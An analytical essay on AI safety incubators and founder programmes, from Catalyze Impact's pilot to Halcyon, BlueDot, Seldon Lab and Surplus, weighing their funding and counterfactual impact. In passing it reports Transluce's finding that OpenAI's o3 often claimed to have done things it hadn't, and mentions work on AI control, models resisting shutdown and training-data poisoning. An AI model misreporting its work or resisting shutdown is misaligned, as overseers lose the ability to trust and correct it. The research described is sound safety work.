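| AI Leadership Collective | Run fellowships for AI company staff | Non-profit | $264,000–532,000 |

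Luthien and Wiser Human both work on AI control, the attempt to prevent harm from a model even if it is working against its users. Catalyze had advertised for technical research organisations, but More Light and the AI Leadership Collective were a different kind of organisation. Staff who had fixed their list of ideas in advance would probably have missed both. They would also have noticed that two teams proposed to automate safety research.

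The ten organisations that named a sum asked for $5 million to $5.8 million in total, if Aintelope's figure is in dollars. Catalyze reported $315,000 for its three examples, about 6% of that total. Other teams had also received money, so the true share was higher.

Seven of the eleven organisations listed only one founder, which is surprising because the programme spent its first phase on finding co-founders. The other four had nine founders between them. Two of the solo founders, Jacques Thibodeau of the unnamed start-up and Ronak Mehta of Lyra Research, soon afterwards founded a non-profit together, Coordinal Research, so 11 of the 16 founders in the post eventually had a partner. Catalyze had aimed for three in five participants to find a co-founder through the programme and still be working with them four months later. It may have met this target, but some of the partners could have known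 each other beforehand, and the count leaves out anyone who left without an organisation.

### TamperSec, More Light and Wiser Human

TamperSec's founder, Jonathan Happel, was building a secure box that can be added to AI hardware in existing servers. The protected hardware holds a secret attestation key that lets outsiders verify it is genuine and unaltered. If the box detects tampering, even at the scale of nanometres, it deletes the key. A country that had agreed by treaty to limit its use of AI chips could then no longer secretly alter them and keep sending reassuring reports. Happel had built two versions, planned to have his own team and outsiders try to break the product's security, and hoped to sell it in 2025. These tests matter most, because a box that an expert can open undetected would give the treaty's other members false confidence.

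More Light's founder, Jay Ready, said the organisation was already protecting a person in conflict with a major AI company, along with witnesses who had suffered intimidation, surveillance and cyberattacks. These are the organisation's own claims, and it didn't name the company. It planned to assemble lawyers and security experts who could respond immediately, keep an emergency fund, and use insiders' cases to press for reforms. If More Light let a source's name leak, that person could lose their career, and the next insider might decide to keep quiet. An incubator would need a security specialist to examine the plan for this risk, because checking that a founder is determined and easy to work with wouldn't reveal it.

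Wiser Human's founders, Gomez and Sebastien Ben M'Barek, had backgrounds in risk management. They planned to work out how AI agents could cause a catastrophe, then give models staged opportunities to misbehave and see which safeguards failed. They wanted to show the results to senior risk managers, who might be more impressed by a demonstration than a paper. By mid-2025 they had $15,000 from the Seed Funding Circle and were seeking $400,000. If that was a year's budget, the $15,000 would last about two weeks. Gomez said the programme had also given them the material for their later, larger grant applications.

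Besides the two founders who joined forces, Cecilia Callas of the AI Leadership Collective also changed her plans quickly. She was soon describing her work as an AI safety communications project, for which she and her co-founder had secured seed funding. This gives some support to choosing people before ideas, since a lengthy study of fellowships for AI company staff before selecting her would have been partly wasted.

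In September 2025 Catalyze Impact described the pilot's organisations as active but didn't say how many still were. It is therefore unclear how many of the eleven remain active in late 2026, and whether TamperSec, More Light and Wiser Human are among them.

### What would have happened anyway

Participants in the pilot estimated that it had sped up their work by about 11 months on average. At the end of the London phase, 85% said it had been at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. The figure for the online phase was 66%. These answers are encouraging, but participants gave them to the people who had just helped them, and had to guess how their year would have gone without the programme.

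Catalyze's contribution varied a great deal from case to case. Jai Dhyani, an experienced machine-learning engineer who founded Luthien, said he had started with no idea how to build a company or a non-profit. Within three months of the programme's end, he had more than a year of runway. Mehta couldn't imagine Coordinal existing without Catalyze. Happel, by contrast, had worked full-time on TamperSec since September 2024, two months before the pilot began, with help from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and two other programmes. Netholabs was already planning its third animal research facility. Catalyze may have helped both organisations, but it didn't cause their founding.

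A programme's effect depends heavily on how many teams would have formed without it, and how soon. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten teams each work for three years after a programme, for a total of 360 months. If three of them would never have formed without it and the other seven would have started 11 months later, the teams would have worked only 7 × 25 = 175 months without it. The programme added 185 months, about half the total. Now suppose only one team would never have formed and the others would have started three months later. Without the programme, the teams would have worked 9 × 33 = 297 months, so it added 63, or about a sixth. Neither calculation subtracts any useful work the founders gave up.

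Selection makes the problem worse, because a good incubator admits the applicants most likely to succeed, who are also the most likely to have succeeded without it. In a later essay, *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd granted that many great founders succeed without an incubator, but pointed out that Y Combinator has produced some great start-ups. Y Combinator also chooses from a very strong field, however, so those start-ups might have succeeded anyway. Kidd acknowledged that he had less support for his views than he would like and that, as a founder himself, he had a conflict of interest. One commenter also wanted many more people to found organisations but thought the essay's arguments were weak. In this commenter's experience, the best organisations came from founders who also wrote a lot and developed a good understanding of the problems as they went.

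To tell whether its programme works, Catalyze could compare participants with the applicants it nearly admitted, as a reader had suggested the Future Fund do with its grants, but it would need several cohorts. Suppose 10 of 16 participants in one cohort and 6 of 16 near misses had a working organisation two years later. Even if the programme had no effect, the participants would be that far ahead by chance about one time in seven.

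The targets Catalyze set before the pilot are a more demanding test than the survey. It wanted at least 30% of the organisations, or four of the 11, to raise more than $1 million each within a year. The largest total in its mid-2025 update was Luthien's, at less than $190,000. Catalyze also wanted the organisations to present at least four papers at leading machine-learning conferences within two years, or by early 2027.

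### After the pilot

In 2023 Catalyze had said that researchers lacked jobs. By September 2025 it said that funding existed but too few talented founders were building the organisations the field needed. It announced several programmes a year from 2026, each aimed at a critical gap in the field, and offered to help founders decide on a direction. This would give staff more say over what founders worked on than they had in the pilot. Ambitious Impact has been moving towards a similar balance by giving founders more say, naming problems in animal welfare and leaving the solutions to them.

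Catalyze was still very small. It was hiring its second and third recruits, a programme lead and a talent lead, and preferred them to live in the San Francisco Bay Area. It planned to open a US office by the end of 2025. The *Founder Toolkit* listed it as an incubator in March 2026. It is unclear how many of the planned programmes have run, or whether Catalyze is accepting applicants now.

Another team has tried a much shorter founder-first programme. One of its organisers, keesbrinkmans (2026), recounts in *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* that after receiving funding, they decided to open a two-week co-founding course in San Francisco a week later, though they had not yet designed it. The first two days brought five sign-ups, three of them spam. The organisers then emailed people they thought suitable, which brought in the most capable participants. They soon filled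 30 places and had to turn away strong candidates. Such speed appeals to people who expect very powerful AI within a few years, but it left the organisers only days to judge the participants, who have two weeks to decide whether to start an organisation with someone they have just met.

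## Future of Life Foundation, Halcyon Futures and BlueDot, 2023 to 2026

Three other organisations mostly avoid forming teams from strangers. The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) decides what kind of organisation is missing and then looks for someone to lead it. Halcyon Futures gets to know accomplished people, sometimes for more than a year, and helps them move into AI safety. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, asks would-be founders to bring a partner they already know.

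### The Future of Life Foundation

FLF's interests extend beyond AI. On its donation page, *Future of Life Foundation*, it describes its mission as steering "transformative technology" towards benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks, partly by developing and supporting institutions. It counts nuclear technology, synthetic biology and nanotechnology as transformative.

According to Parse (2026), FLF's staff look for gaps, decide which new organisations should exist, recruit leaders and help them launch, with the aim of starting three to five organisations a year. Parse compiles its profiles from chatbots' answers, so it is a weak source for this target, which also doesn't show how many organisations FLF has launched. The target would be ambitious. Snodin estimated that Rethink Priorities needed 2.5 FTE-years of work per launch, and at that rate FLF would need 7.5 to 12.5 FTE-years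 annually.

Parse lists Anthony Aguirre as FLF's president and Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and Meia Chita-Tegmark as board members. All four co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. An organisation that FLF starts can probably expect good introductions. But Tallinn also funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, so a new organisation might apply for his money after a board he sits on helped create it. If this small group has misjudged what the field lacks, the new organisation's founders may not hear about it until they approach a funder outside the group.

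The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) has also tried choosing a topic and leaving the projects to other people. Its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* invited researchers and builders to spend 12 weeks, from July to October 2025, on AI tools that help people coordinate and work out what is true. Fellows would plan and test pilot projects with advice from experts. FLF called this an "incubator fellowship" and thought such tools could be decisive in averting existential risk.

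The stipend was $25,000 to $50,000 for twelve weeks, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a month. That is two to three times what Rethink Priorities had offered its founders, but fellows would still need other funding once the twelve weeks ended.

Twelve weeks is a reasonable time to test software. A fellow who builds a tool for checking the sources in a policy report can watch officials use it and see whether they catch more errors. It is much harder to tell whether better reasoning by officials makes an AI catastrophe less likely. Lobbyists for a reckless company could also use the same tool.

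### Halcyon's search for experienced people

Mike McCormick was a partner at the venture capital firm GPV until 2022 and founded Halcyon in 2023. He had assembled the group of entrepreneurs that Rethink Priorities hoped to present its ideas to.

In an October 2025 interview on The Delphi Podcast, Mike McCormick described a 40-year-old who has run a large company, goes to an AI safety conference and finds that everybody is 23 and a little quirky. The newcomer sees no peers and drifts away. McCormick thinks people rarely make an unusual career move unless others they respect have done so first, so Halcyon runs retreats, makes introductions and gives career advice. It also offers grants, but most of the people it helps haven't received one, often because they were already rich.

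McCormick said Halcyon had started 16 organisations and companies in two years and helped them raise about $250 million. Founder Lodge's investor database entry, *Halcyon Futures*, repeats a later claim of more than 20 organisations and over $300 million. These are his own figures, and a few large companies can account for most of the money in such a total. The amount raised also reflects how much investors and donors liked the organisations, which may have little to do with how much safer the organisations make AI.

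To explain how Halcyon looks for projects, McCormick described a retreat for about 20 leaders in AI and AI security. The hosts drew a grid on the floor, with one axis running from slowing AI development to speeding it up and the other from centralising control of AI to decentralising it. Guests stood where they thought the world should be. Halcyon tries to back projects that people in all four corners would want. MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)* lists several areas for such projects, including defences against cyberattacks, protection for the weights of AI models (the numbers that make up a trained model) and ways to monitor large computing clusters.

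The grid is a good way to find projects that won't divide Halcyon's supporters, but it also rules out some projects before anyone has considered their merits. A campaign to pause AI development can't satisfy people who want to speed it up, even if a pause would do more good than anything else on the list. McCormick considers a pause unachievable anyway. The grid can also favor projects that nobody knows how to carry out, because people in all four corners may still want them.

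McCormick examines founders more closely than ideas. He looks for a reason why this person, out of perhaps 25 with the same idea, should succeed. Halcyon backed a company that is building computing centres secure enough to resist foreign intelligence services. For this work, McCormick preferred a team with long experience of protecting secrets from hostile states over, say, a 25-year-old former Google product manager.

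He also looks for commitment to the mission, which is harder to judge because good founders know how to tell investors what they want to hear. He asks whether they have given up something valuable, such as an easy path to money and prestige, and whether they will accept independent directors or a legal form that protects the company's purpose. The first test works less well on Halcyon grantees, because the grant makes leaving a job less expensive. When McCormick turns against a founder, he said, it is often "just like the vibe".

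He makes the fund's investment decisions alone, after consulting advisers who include senior staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He estimated that at GPV, persuading the founder was 20% of the work on a deal and persuading his own investment committee was 80%. Deciding alone is faster and makes it easier to fund unusual ideas, but no colleague can overrule him when his instincts are wrong.

### Who started Goodfire and Transluce

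Goodfire is McCormick's best example. Eric Ho was running RippleMatch, a recruiting company, when he began to worry about advanced AI. Halcyon offered him and his head of AI, Dan Balsam, grants to leave their jobs. It then held a retreat where they met AI researchers and, by McCormick's account, came across mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. They founded Goodfire to build tools for it, and Halcyon invested in the company's first funding round.

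This account describes something close to a complete incubation, but McCormick gave it to a friendly interviewer from another investment firm, and other accounts assign credit differently. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024), the company's own announcement, names seven venture funds, not including Halcyon, and mentions several individual investors. South Park Commons, one of the seven, presents Goodfire as one of its own companies on its page *Goodfire*. The page also names a third founder, Tom McGrath, a former DeepMind researcher interested in interpretability, whom McCormick did not mention.

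None of this contradicts McCormick, since an investor can easily be too small to appear in an announcement, and the grants came before there was a company to announce. But it does make Halcyon's counterfactual impact hard to estimate. Ho had already founded one successful company and was looking for a way into AI safety, so he might have found another community and started something similar a year later.

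Goodfire has since raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation, as it announced in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Halcyon has been better than earlier incubators at finding projects that suit people with ordinary business experience, partly because large companies now pay for tools that make AI more reliable. It also gave a grant to Rune Kvist, who founded the AI Underwriting Company. Start-ups that sell AI agents can include the company's insurance, so a cautious hospital or bank knows who will pay if an agent leaks data or misstates a policy.

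Halcyon's role in Transluce is less clear. The *Founder Toolkit* credits Halcyon with helping to launch it. Transluce's *Our Purpose* thanks Halcyon and Schmidt Sciences for their support, which could mean anything from a founding grant to a later donation. Transluce's founders needed less help than Ho to enter the field. Jacob Steinhardt already led an AI safety group at Berkeley, and Sarah Schwettmann had founded two non-profits.

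The case for Transluce itself is stronger. It launched in October 2024 and builds AI tools for examining other AI systems. More than 25 organisations have used one of them, Docent, to analyse how AI agents behave. Before OpenAI released its o3 model, Transluce found that o3 often claimed to have done things it hadn't. These results come from Transluce's own funding appeal, *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*, but two well-known safety researchers, Neel Nanda and Ethan Perez, praised the work in the comments. Transluce was trying to raise $11 million that year and got about 20% of its funding from customers. A venture fund would have had little reason to back it, which is an argument for Halcyon having a charity as well as a fund.

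### A charity and a fund under one founder

Halcyon began as a charity and much later added the venture fund, whose investors hope for a financial return. The money is separate, but the charity's work also helps the fund. McCormick compared the charity to the fund's "platform team", the staff at a venture firm who build relationships with researchers, officials and potential customers. A quarter to a third of the fund's investments have been in people whom Halcyon first helped to change careers, and McCormick had often known them for over a year when the fund invested.

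Suppose a charity gives someone $100,000 to leave a job, and a fund started by the charity's founder later buys 5% of that person's company for $500,000. If the company becomes worth $1 billion and the stake stays at 5%, the fund's investors hold a stake worth $50 million. Although the charity paid for the riskiest step, it gets nothing unless it negotiated a share. Its donors may not mind if the company reduces the danger from AI, since that is why they gave.

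A more serious worry is that founders may ask Halcyon whether to start a company or a non-profit, when it can profit only if they choose a company. McCormick says he doesn't care which they choose, and Halcyon has helped start many non-profits. It also funds projects that can't bring it a return, such as UK AISI's Alignment Project. But McCormick wants to be the first investor in any company that results, so founders would be wise to ask somebody else as well.

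### BlueDot's Incubator Week

BlueDot has trained over 10,000 people since 2022. It came to think the field needed new organisations as well as more people to work in them. In autumn 2025 it invited seven people to its London office for what they expected to be an intensive course. On the first day, staff realised they were running an incubator and told the group that the plan had changed.

BlueDot aimed to produce at least one pair of co-founders in five days. It later admitted that by the end of the first day it was clear no two participants would start something together. The participants still wrote six proposals, on subjects such as data-centre security and crisis simulations. Staff decided to screen applicants better in future and to try to attract people who arrived in pairs.

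The week did lead to one organisation. According to BlueDot's *Announcing incubator week v2*, BlueDot gave £50,000 to Exona, a start-up that prices the risks of AI models. A month later, Exona had raised more money and was hiring. BlueDot may have found a good founder even though it failed to match any.

BlueDot scheduled two more London rounds for November and December, mainly for people who had done well on its courses. It has since moved the programme to San Francisco. For *Incubator Week*, BlueDot invites pairs of friends, colleagues or early co-founders, and occasionally an outstanding person who applies alone. It pays all their expenses and offers up to $200,000 within two weeks if it likes their pitch. Applicants don't need an idea, but they must know the field and be ready to leave their jobs if the week goes well.

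BlueDot reports that 50 people have taken part and that they have raised over $10 million from other funders. That averages over $200,000 each, but one or two companies could have raised most of it. Alumni are building organisations that, for example, test whether models resist being shut down or look for undeclared computing power that might breach a treaty. Some participants took jobs in AI safety or grants to change careers instead of founding an organisation.

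BlueDot's page for the programme doesn't give the number of organisations formed or the number still running. BlueDot's *Grants* reports 19 seed grants worth $1.5 million, an average of about $79,000. Those grants include biosecurity projects and are open to people who never attended the week, so we can't work out either number from them. A survival rate wouldn't mean much yet, because the first round was only about a year ago and a seed grant lasts 6 to 12 months. Most surviving organisations would have had to raise money only once or twice.

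### What five days can reveal

Two people working five eight-hour days have 80 hours between them. Charity Entrepreneurship once spent 80 hours on each of its shortlisted health policy ideas, and Buhl's proposal for a crisis planning unit took 20. A week is therefore long enough for a pair to find serious flaws in an idea, if they choose the idea early.

The plan for the November round left less time than that. Participants would spend Monday working out how a threat might develop, and call leading experts by the end of Tuesday. They would revise their ideas on Wednesday, write a pitch on Thursday and ask for money on Friday. The expert calls are probably the most useful part, since one call can reveal that other groups already do the work. But an expert may encourage strangers on a first call and then back away when they discuss the details, as many of the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project's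 patrons did. A pair might not have time for that second conversation before their pitch is due on Thursday.

The week is better suited to testing the team. Suppose ten pairs attend and three of them would work well together for years. If 80% of the well-matched pairs and 40% of the mismatched ones continue afterwards, on average 2.4 well-matched pairs and 2.8 mismatched ones remain. The share of well-matched pairs rises from 30% to 46%, so more than half of the new teams are still mismatched. But about four mismatched pairs have learned that they don't work well together by taking a week's leave, when they might otherwise have resigned from their jobs first.

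These percentages are guesses, and the real ones depend on what two people learn about each other during the week. They can learn whether they argue productively and whether each of them can drop a bad idea gracefully, but not how they behave when a grant is late or who will do the accounts eight months in. Friends and former colleagues may already know some of this, which is the best reason for BlueDot's preference for pairs. That preference also makes an able person whose friends have no interest in AI safety less likely to get in. BlueDot offers a database of potential co-founders, but a pair who met there last month have little more shared history than two strangers.

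### A founder in residence

Someone who manages projects at Manifund proposes a different remedy in unfinished notes from 2026 on a Manifold Markets site. A talented person would work closely with the host on one of the host's own ideas, then leave with it to form a separate organisation. Unlike the founder in residence Rethink Priorities wanted in 2023, this person would start from the host's list of projects.

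The author thinks AI safety has plenty of ideas but is "bad at execution". The author also thinks no AI safety incubator has succeeded, so incubators may be the wrong model. The notes don't define success. Many people would count Luthien, from Catalyze's pilot, as a modest success, though nobody has yet shown that it made AI safer. There is even less evidence for the alternative, only one project (a conference called The Curve) and three others that the author thinks may follow.

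The arrangement would let a host watch somebody work for months before trusting them with an organisation, which is a better test of a founder than any interview or five-day course. It would be a much weaker test of the idea, because the resident would be reluctant to criticise something the host thought of, likes and is paying for. An outside funder could correct for this by judging the project before it leaves the host. The author also admits to having too many projects to manage already, which is a good reason to want founders but raises doubts about how much time a resident would get.

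The notes leave open what legal structure should hold the projects. The options listed are a venture fund, a university and a company like Alphabet, whose profitable search business pays for its other ventures. The notes also mention the "failure" of Effective Ventures, the charity that had to settle with FTX's bankruptcy estate. Projects that share a legal entity also share its debts. A resident therefore needs to know when the project will become independent and who will then own its name, software and remaining money.

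### Speed against depth

| | Time involved | What gets the closest look | Influence after launch | Usual way in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLF | 12 weeks for the fellowship | The gap to fill | Unclear | Recruitment by staff, or an application to the fellowship |
| Halcyon | Sometimes over a year before investing | The founder | A shareholder's, where it invests | McCormick's contacts, or a start-up's search for investors |
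| BlueDot | Five days, then up to two weeks for a grant | The pair and their pitch | A grantmaker's | An application, usually with a partner |
| Founder in residence | Probably months | The resident's work | Undecided | Probably the host's contacts |

The quick decisions in this table depend on existing relationships. McCormick can invest without a committee because he may have known the founder for a year, and BlueDot can decide within two weeks partly because the two founders have already chosen each other. An incubator without these connections has to assess and pair founders itself, as Charity Entrepreneurship does with thousands of applicants, or accept more mistakes. Relying on existing relationships saves time, but it favours people who already live near the right offices and get invited to the right retreats. BlueDot's courses reduce this bias slightly, because people without connections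 can use them to get noticed.

Knowing a founder also helps an incubator judge the person more than the plan, so it still has to decide how long to spend vetting the idea. Suppose that one unvetted idea in five is worthwhile, and that six months of vetting raises this to three in ten. Suppose also that a worthwhile project does one unit of good each month until very powerful AI arrives. If that is 36 months away, launching at once yields an expected 0.2 × 36 = 7.2 units, and vetting first yields 0.3 × 30 = 9. If it is only 12 months away, launching at once yields 2.4 units and vetting first yields 1.8. The two options are equal at 18 months.

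The result changes if some projects are harmful. If one unvetted idea in ten would do a unit of harm each month, and vetting would catch them all, then launching at once yields only 1.2 units over the 12 months, and vetting first is better even on the short timeline. BlueDot's two-week decision is therefore easy to defend for a project that can do little worse than waste its grant. Another group of its alumni is working on defences against people who secretly corrupt a model's training data. Such a group may have to develop new attacks to test a defence, so before it is funded, a specialist should ask how it will keep those attacks secret.

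## Start-up programmes for AI safety companies, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, several programmes have set out to produce more AI safety companies like Goodfire and Exona. In 2021 the organisers of the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project argued against copying Y Combinator, partly because longtermist projects had no paying customers to react to a rough first version. A few years later, some AI safety projects did have customers. AI developers were paying outsiders to test their models, and businesses that used AI agents wanted to know what the agents might get wrong.

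### The case for a company

To double in size, a charity has to raise twice as much from donors, whereas a company can grow on revenue from customers and sell shares to investors who would never donate. The April 2025 forum post *Consider starting a for-profit company instead* puts the practical limit for a non-profit at about $30 million a year, or roughly 150 staff, and points out that many companies are larger.

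That limit may be too low for AI safety now. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution would cover four years at $40 million a year. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, part of Resolution was once Timaeus, a research group that began with $143,000 from four regrantors in August 2023. A charity can therefore also grow fast if a very large donor likes its work. But this was the largest AI safety grant Coefficient had made, and few founders can plan on getting a similar one.

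Founders also learn quickly from customers whether anyone wants their product. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* (2026) quotes a commenter, Dave Orr, who thinks people at non-profits can easily spend years on work that sounds good to funders but changes nothing, because they get feedback about once a year. A company finds out within weeks if its product doesn't sell, but it may not learn why. Customers might dislike the product, think it too expensive or never have heard of it.

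*Don't default to nonprofit* (Carol N and Austin, 2026) argues for companies but acknowledges their main limit, which is that they get paid only for benefits they can withhold from people who don't pay. A company can charge a bank for software that catches an AI agent's mistakes, but it can't charge everyone who benefits from a lower chance of catastrophe.

Non-profits can also charge fees. In the same essay, Manifund, a non-profit, explains that it gets most of its income from a 5% fee on donations made through its platform. It loses this income if donors and grantees stop finding the platform useful. Manifund prefers this to asking a grantmaker to estimate how much good it does. Fee income is a reasonable test of whether people like the service, but a poor test of whether the service does good, because Manifund earns $5,000 on a $100,000 donation whether the funded project does good or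 harm.

### New donors as customers

Austin Chen of Manifund thinks 2026 is an unusually good time to start a company because of the money he expects from Anthropic's employees and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large share of OpenAI. Most of it will go to American charities, which can legally buy services from companies and invest in them. The charities will need software for hiring, publishing and reviewing grants, so somebody can make a living selling it to them. In *Surplus*, Chen (2026) estimated the opportunity at $100 billion.

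Since a 2025 talk, *How to spend 100x more on safety*, he had been predicting that billions of dollars' worth of Anthropic and OpenAI shares would soon be available for safety work. When he discussed funding with Oliver Habryka in 2026, he had heard a forecast of $100 million that year, $10 billion the next and $1 trillion the year after. Habryka found the increase to $10 billion plausible but was less convinced by the increase to $1 trillion. He expected donors to commit a great deal of money in 2026 but distribute little of it.

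Donors have committed very large sums, but little of the money is known to have reached AI safety groups. Nobody knows how much of the Anthropic co-founders' pledge will go to AI safety, and many of the company's employees can't yet sell most of their shares. In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation announced a $25 billion commitment to be divided between health research and what it calls AI resilience. The biggest safety grant of 2026, to Resolution, came from Coefficient, which has funded the field for a decade.

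The $100 billion figure is also hard to reconcile with what charities spend. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s estimates suggest that donors will give about $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026. If the recipients spend a tenth of that on products from outside companies, those companies will share about $180 million, which could comfortably support ten start-ups. Charities would have to spend more than 500 times as much on these products for annual sales to reach $100 billion.

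Revenue from charities is also weaker evidence of a product's value than revenue from businesses such as law firms. A charity pays with a donor's money, and if the same donor has invested in the seller, the charity may feel some pressure to buy. Still, a charity that uses a hiring tool every week can judge it far better than a donor who has only read about it.

Some donors will fund companies directly. Habryka's new funding platform, Lightcone Commons, opened in 2026, and companies, charities and individuals can all apply through its *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* page. Ought, the non-profit from which the research-software company Elicit grew, sponsors the fund. A few of the platform's funders can make only charitable grants, so a company may have fewer potential backers there than a charity with the same plan.

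### Entrepreneur First and Fifty Years

Two of the programmes come from ordinary start-up investors and have only loose links to effective altruism. Entrepreneur First, a London investor that backs people before they have a company, opened def/acc in 2024. The name is short for "defensive acceleration", the idea that people should speed up technologies that protect against attack more than those that help attackers. Fifty Years, a San Francisco venture firm, runs 5050, which helps scientists and engineers become founders and has included an AI track.

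Both programmes choose people first and give them a theme rather than a list of projects. The def/acc theme is broad enough to cover a tool that finds weaknesses in hospital software, autonomous weapons, or a program that diagnoses illness. The diagnostic program might be an excellent product without making an AI catastrophe any less likely. A donor who cares about existential risk would therefore have to assess each company, because acceptance by the programme is little evidence that a company reduces that risk.

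### How a SAFE works

Seldon Lab and Surplus, the two programmes with closer ties to effective altruism, both use a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity). An investor pays now and receives shares later, usually when the company first sells shares at an agreed price. This lets a very new company raise money without first agreeing on what it is worth. A SAFE isn't a loan, so the company pays no interest and has no repayment date.

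The investor usually gets a valuation cap, which limits the price at which the money turns into shares. Surplus offers $100,000 with a "post-money" cap of $2 million, meaning the $2 million includes the SAFE money. The $100,000 therefore buys at least 5% of the company, measured just before the next investors put money in.

Suppose that a year later a venture fund values the company at $8 million and invests another $2 million. The company is now worth $10 million and the fund owns 20%. Surplus's stake shrinks by a fifth, from 5% to 4%, which is worth $400,000. The founders hold the other 76% if they have given shares to nobody else. If the fund had valued the company at only $1 million before investing, the cap wouldn't have mattered. Surplus's $100,000 would have converted at the fund's lower price into a 10% stake, which the fund's investment would then have diluted.

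If Surplus backed ten companies on these terms and each stake shrank to 4%, it would recover its $1 million once the companies had sold for a total of $25 million. A single sale at that price would be enough, even if the other nine companies failed. But a SAFE normally converts only when a company sells shares or somebody buys the company. A small website that covers its costs from fees for twenty years could therefore do a lot of good without returning any money to Surplus.

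### Seldon Lab

Seldon runs a for-profit accelerator for companies that work on AI security and assurance (evidence that an AI system behaves as its maker claims). It has two founders. Esben Kran also co-founded Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, and Finn Metz has a background in venture capital and private equity. Seldon's *Build the Future of AI Safety* describes the first batch, in 2025, as an invitation-only pilot. Manifund counts four start-ups in that batch. They worked at Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco that Chen also helps to run.

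Seldon wanted 5 to 10 teams for its second batch, from January to April 2026. It published a "request for startups", which resembles the requests for proposals that Nonlinear favoured in 2021. Seldon describes what it wants built, mainly security infrastructure for AI and tools for assurance and governance, and founders propose a company. Unlike a foundation that requests proposals and pays for the work, Seldon buys part of a company that must then find customers. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Request For Startups, AI Security* advertised investments of up to $500,000, five times what Surplus offers.

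Seldon Lab told prospective applicants that "AGI security will become the second largest industry in history". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) A forecast like this helps attract ambitious founders and investors whether or not it is right.

Donors can support Seldon itself through a SAFE. They put money into an account at Manifund, which invests it in Seldon, which in turn invests in the start-ups. Any profit goes back to the donor's Manifund account, where the donor can donate or invest it again. This looks attractive because a failed investment costs the donor the same as a failed donation. But the donor's return depends on the companies' sales, so donors could easily start judging the companies by sales.

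Seldon Labs says the four companies in its first batch, including Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs, together raised over $10 million and signed contracts with developers such as xAI and Anthropic. Andon Labs tests AI agents by letting them run small businesses, Lucid Computing works on ways to verify where AI chips are, and Workshop Labs builds personal AI that its users control. These are good commercial results for young companies, but they are self-reported and don't measure how much the products reduce risk.

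When Charbel-Raphael Segerie asked on Manifund what difference the programme had made, Kran said Seldon had been responsible for at least $565,000 of direct investment that wouldn't otherwise have happened. That is less than 6% of the $10 million, although he also credited the programme with the success of a Workshop Labs funding round and said the company had reported this independently. He said Seldon had also blocked a predatory investor who might have had a 40% chance of destroying one company's mission within two years. The 40% is a guess, and nobody can check what the investor would have done.

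Kran added that the founders mostly had strong and usually good opinions, so Seldon had less effect on their overall direction than it might have had on other people. It had still helped some of them switch to business models more likely to make money. Whether that was good for safety depends on the switch. A company that switches from selling to worried researchers to selling to banks may survive to do more good, or may become an ordinary software supplier. Seldon's list of the most likely ways for its second batch to fail includes companies drifting away from safety-critical problems, too little staff time, and strong founders taking jobs at AI companies instead.

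### Surplus

Chen announced Surplus on 12 June 2026 as an incubator for software start-ups that create "massive public good". Manifund and Mox organise it. In a late-May draft of the plan (Manifund, 2026), Habryka's organisation Lightcone had a larger part, with weekly office hours from Habryka and desks at Lighthaven, its Berkeley venue. By the time applications opened, Mox had replaced Lightcone and the start had moved back a week.

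The programme runs for twelve weeks in San Francisco, from 27 July to 16 October. Participants spend the first two weeks choosing ideas and co-founders. They spend the other ten building the product, seeing mentors every week and having dinner with more experienced founders. On the last day, Demo Day, they present to investors and donors. Chen planned for about ten founders, who might form five to ten companies. He told Habryka that he was copying Y Combinator's early years, when its batches were small enough for everyone to know each other.

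Surplus asks for projects in three categories:

- software that uses AI to help people reason, forecast or settle disputes
- public websites that explain important ideas, such as *AI 2027*, an illustrated scenario of how AI might develop
- infrastructure for effective altruists and AI safety groups, such as job boards, funding platforms and tools for reviewing grants.

The assistants agency could have fit the last category, at least if somebody had turned it into an app. Chen also accepts ideas outside the list, so Surplus is founder-first, though it strongly suggests what founders might build. He chose fields in which he has built things himself, including Manifund and the prediction market Manifold. This impressed Habryka, who was tentatively excited about Surplus. Habryka says he has advised perhaps two dozen people not to start incubators, usually because they had never done valuable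 work in the field they wanted to help.

Applicants filled in a form and had a video interview. Chen's announcement lists the virtues he wanted, including honesty, speed, thrift and a willingness to take out the trash. It describes no panel of experts and no separate check for downside risk. Habryka raised this risk with Chen, telling him he was too trusting of people. He predicted that an incubator like this would produce some founders who made the world worse and who, once influential, would have every reason to discourage anyone from saying so. Most of the projects on Surplus's list could do only modest harm, but a tool that reviews grants could quietly influence where millions of dollars go if many funders adopted it.

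Applications were due on 24 June, with decisions promised by 1 July. In early July, Manifund extended the deadline to 10 July. By then Chen had interviewed 20 founders, sent the first acceptances and raised $1.5 million, none of which he had when he spoke to Habryka. The money would pay for ten investments and leave $500,000 for other costs. The new deadline, seventeen days before the programme's start, suggests that he hadn't yet found all the founders he wanted, even though Scott Alexander's widely read blog, Astral Codex Ten, had advertised the programme in June in *Open Thread 438*.

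Chen had expected to struggle to recruit from the start-up world, since Y Combinator offers more money and is far better known. He worried that he would be embarrassed to offer his terms to anyone who had already sold a company. Habryka suggested offering such people better terms, but Chen hates negotiating and preferred one standard deal. His offer of $100,000 and three months among like-minded people is better for a first-time founder than the $50,000 grant they might otherwise apply for.

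No public list of the founders or companies is known as of early October 2026, so Demo Day on the 16th will probably provide the first evidence of what they have built. In the May draft, Manifund hoped first for projects that did enormous good and second for profitable investments. Manifund also pointed out that it and Lightcone might hire founders whose projects failed, after watching them work for three months. Such hires would help both organisations but wouldn't add new projects to the field.

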